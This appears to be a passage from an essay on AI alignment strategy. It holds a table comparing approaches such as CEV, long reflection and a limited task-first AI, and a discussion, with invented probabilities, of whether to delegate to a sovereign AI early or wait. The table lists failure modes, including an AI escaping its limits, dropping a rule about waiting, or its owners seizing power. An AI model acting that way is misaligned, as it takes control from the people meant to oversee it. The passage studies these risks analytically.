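| Limited task first | Nobody at first, then people or a later AI | The limits on the AI and the people who give the orders | The AI escapes its limits, or its owners seize power |
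| Predicted orders | The AI, but only to the next answer | Its predictions and its overseers | It acts on a plan they would approve by mistake |
| Formal indirect normativity | A simulated deliberation, whose result the AI estimates | The exact definition | The AI serves a deliberation that went wrong |
| Moral rightness | The AI, by working out what is right | That "right" has a meaning the AI can find | It finds the wrong answer, or one that people can't live with |
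| Moral permissibility | The AI, within moral limits | Both CEV and the AI's account of morality | It draws the limits in the wrong place |
| Coherent aggregated volition | Almost nobody | People's present values and the method of combining them | It makes present mistakes permanent |
| Long reflection | People, with help from AI | Institutions, and the AI's neutrality | War, accident or manipulation cuts the reflection short or distorts it |
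| Enhancing people in step with the AI | People, as they become more intelligent | The AI's rule about waiting, and the safety of enhancement | The AI drops the rule, or a rival overtakes it |

### Delegating early or waiting

The best argument for delegating early is that somebody else may not wait. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter said that an international project would be more ethical than a small private one but would probably not lead to a better result. The commenter argued that if the international project paused to seek the world's agreement, another group would build the AI in the meantime.

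Waiting also leaves someone in charge of the AI in the meantime. If a company or government controls the only powerful AI for 20 years, its values could shape the future before any reflection has finished. Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, accepts that whoever builds such an AI faces an enormous moral hazard, and recommends "passing the buck to the right decision process" rather than imposing their own preferences. CEV is meant to be that kind of process, and a project that adopted it early would have less time to grow attached to its own power.

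MIRI's argument for delay is that people know very little about what a good long-term future looks like. If they rush to lock one in, they are likely to make catastrophic mistakes in choosing it and in carrying it out. People could later correct mistakes made during a stable period, but probably not a mistake in a sovereign's goal. They could also use the time to learn from working with advanced systems that are not sovereigns.

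How long a project should wait depends on its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has a 10 per cent chance of getting CEV right today and would have a 60 per cent chance after 20 more years of research. If a rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of launching a disastrous AI, humanity has a 36 per cent chance of getting through the 20 years without such a launch (0.95²⁰). Waiting then gives a 22 per cent chance of success, about twice the chance from going ahead now. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, waiting gives only about 7 per cent. The two choices have the same chance of success at a yearly risk of roughly 8.6 per cent.

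A limited system could change this by removing the rivals. If that worked, the project could take its 20 years and have its 60 per cent chance. Using a limited system first would therefore be better than attempting CEV immediately if the limited system had more than a one in six chance of working (0.1/0.6). This threshold is low if Yudkowsky's 2016 view was right and may be too high if his 2022 view was, though by then he thought CEV's chances were even worse.

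The calculation treats all failures as equally bad. A limited system that failed to finish its task might leave people alive to try again, whereas a sovereign that slightly misunderstood human wishes could produce an outcome worse than extinction by keeping people alive and continuing to act on its misunderstanding.

It also assumes that 20 years of research would help. If Yudkowsky was right in 2023, research by unenhanced people might never raise the chance of success much. Dai had long suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, and trying to delay AI until they grew up. A commenter objected that most of today's geniuses don't work on making AI safe, and that they have probably done more to bring dangerous AI closer than to make AI safe. More of them would speed up both kinds of research, so the world might reach the same point sooner.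 Enhancement would therefore help only if the delay lasted the decades it takes to raise and educate a generation, or if the new geniuses chose what to work on better than today's do.
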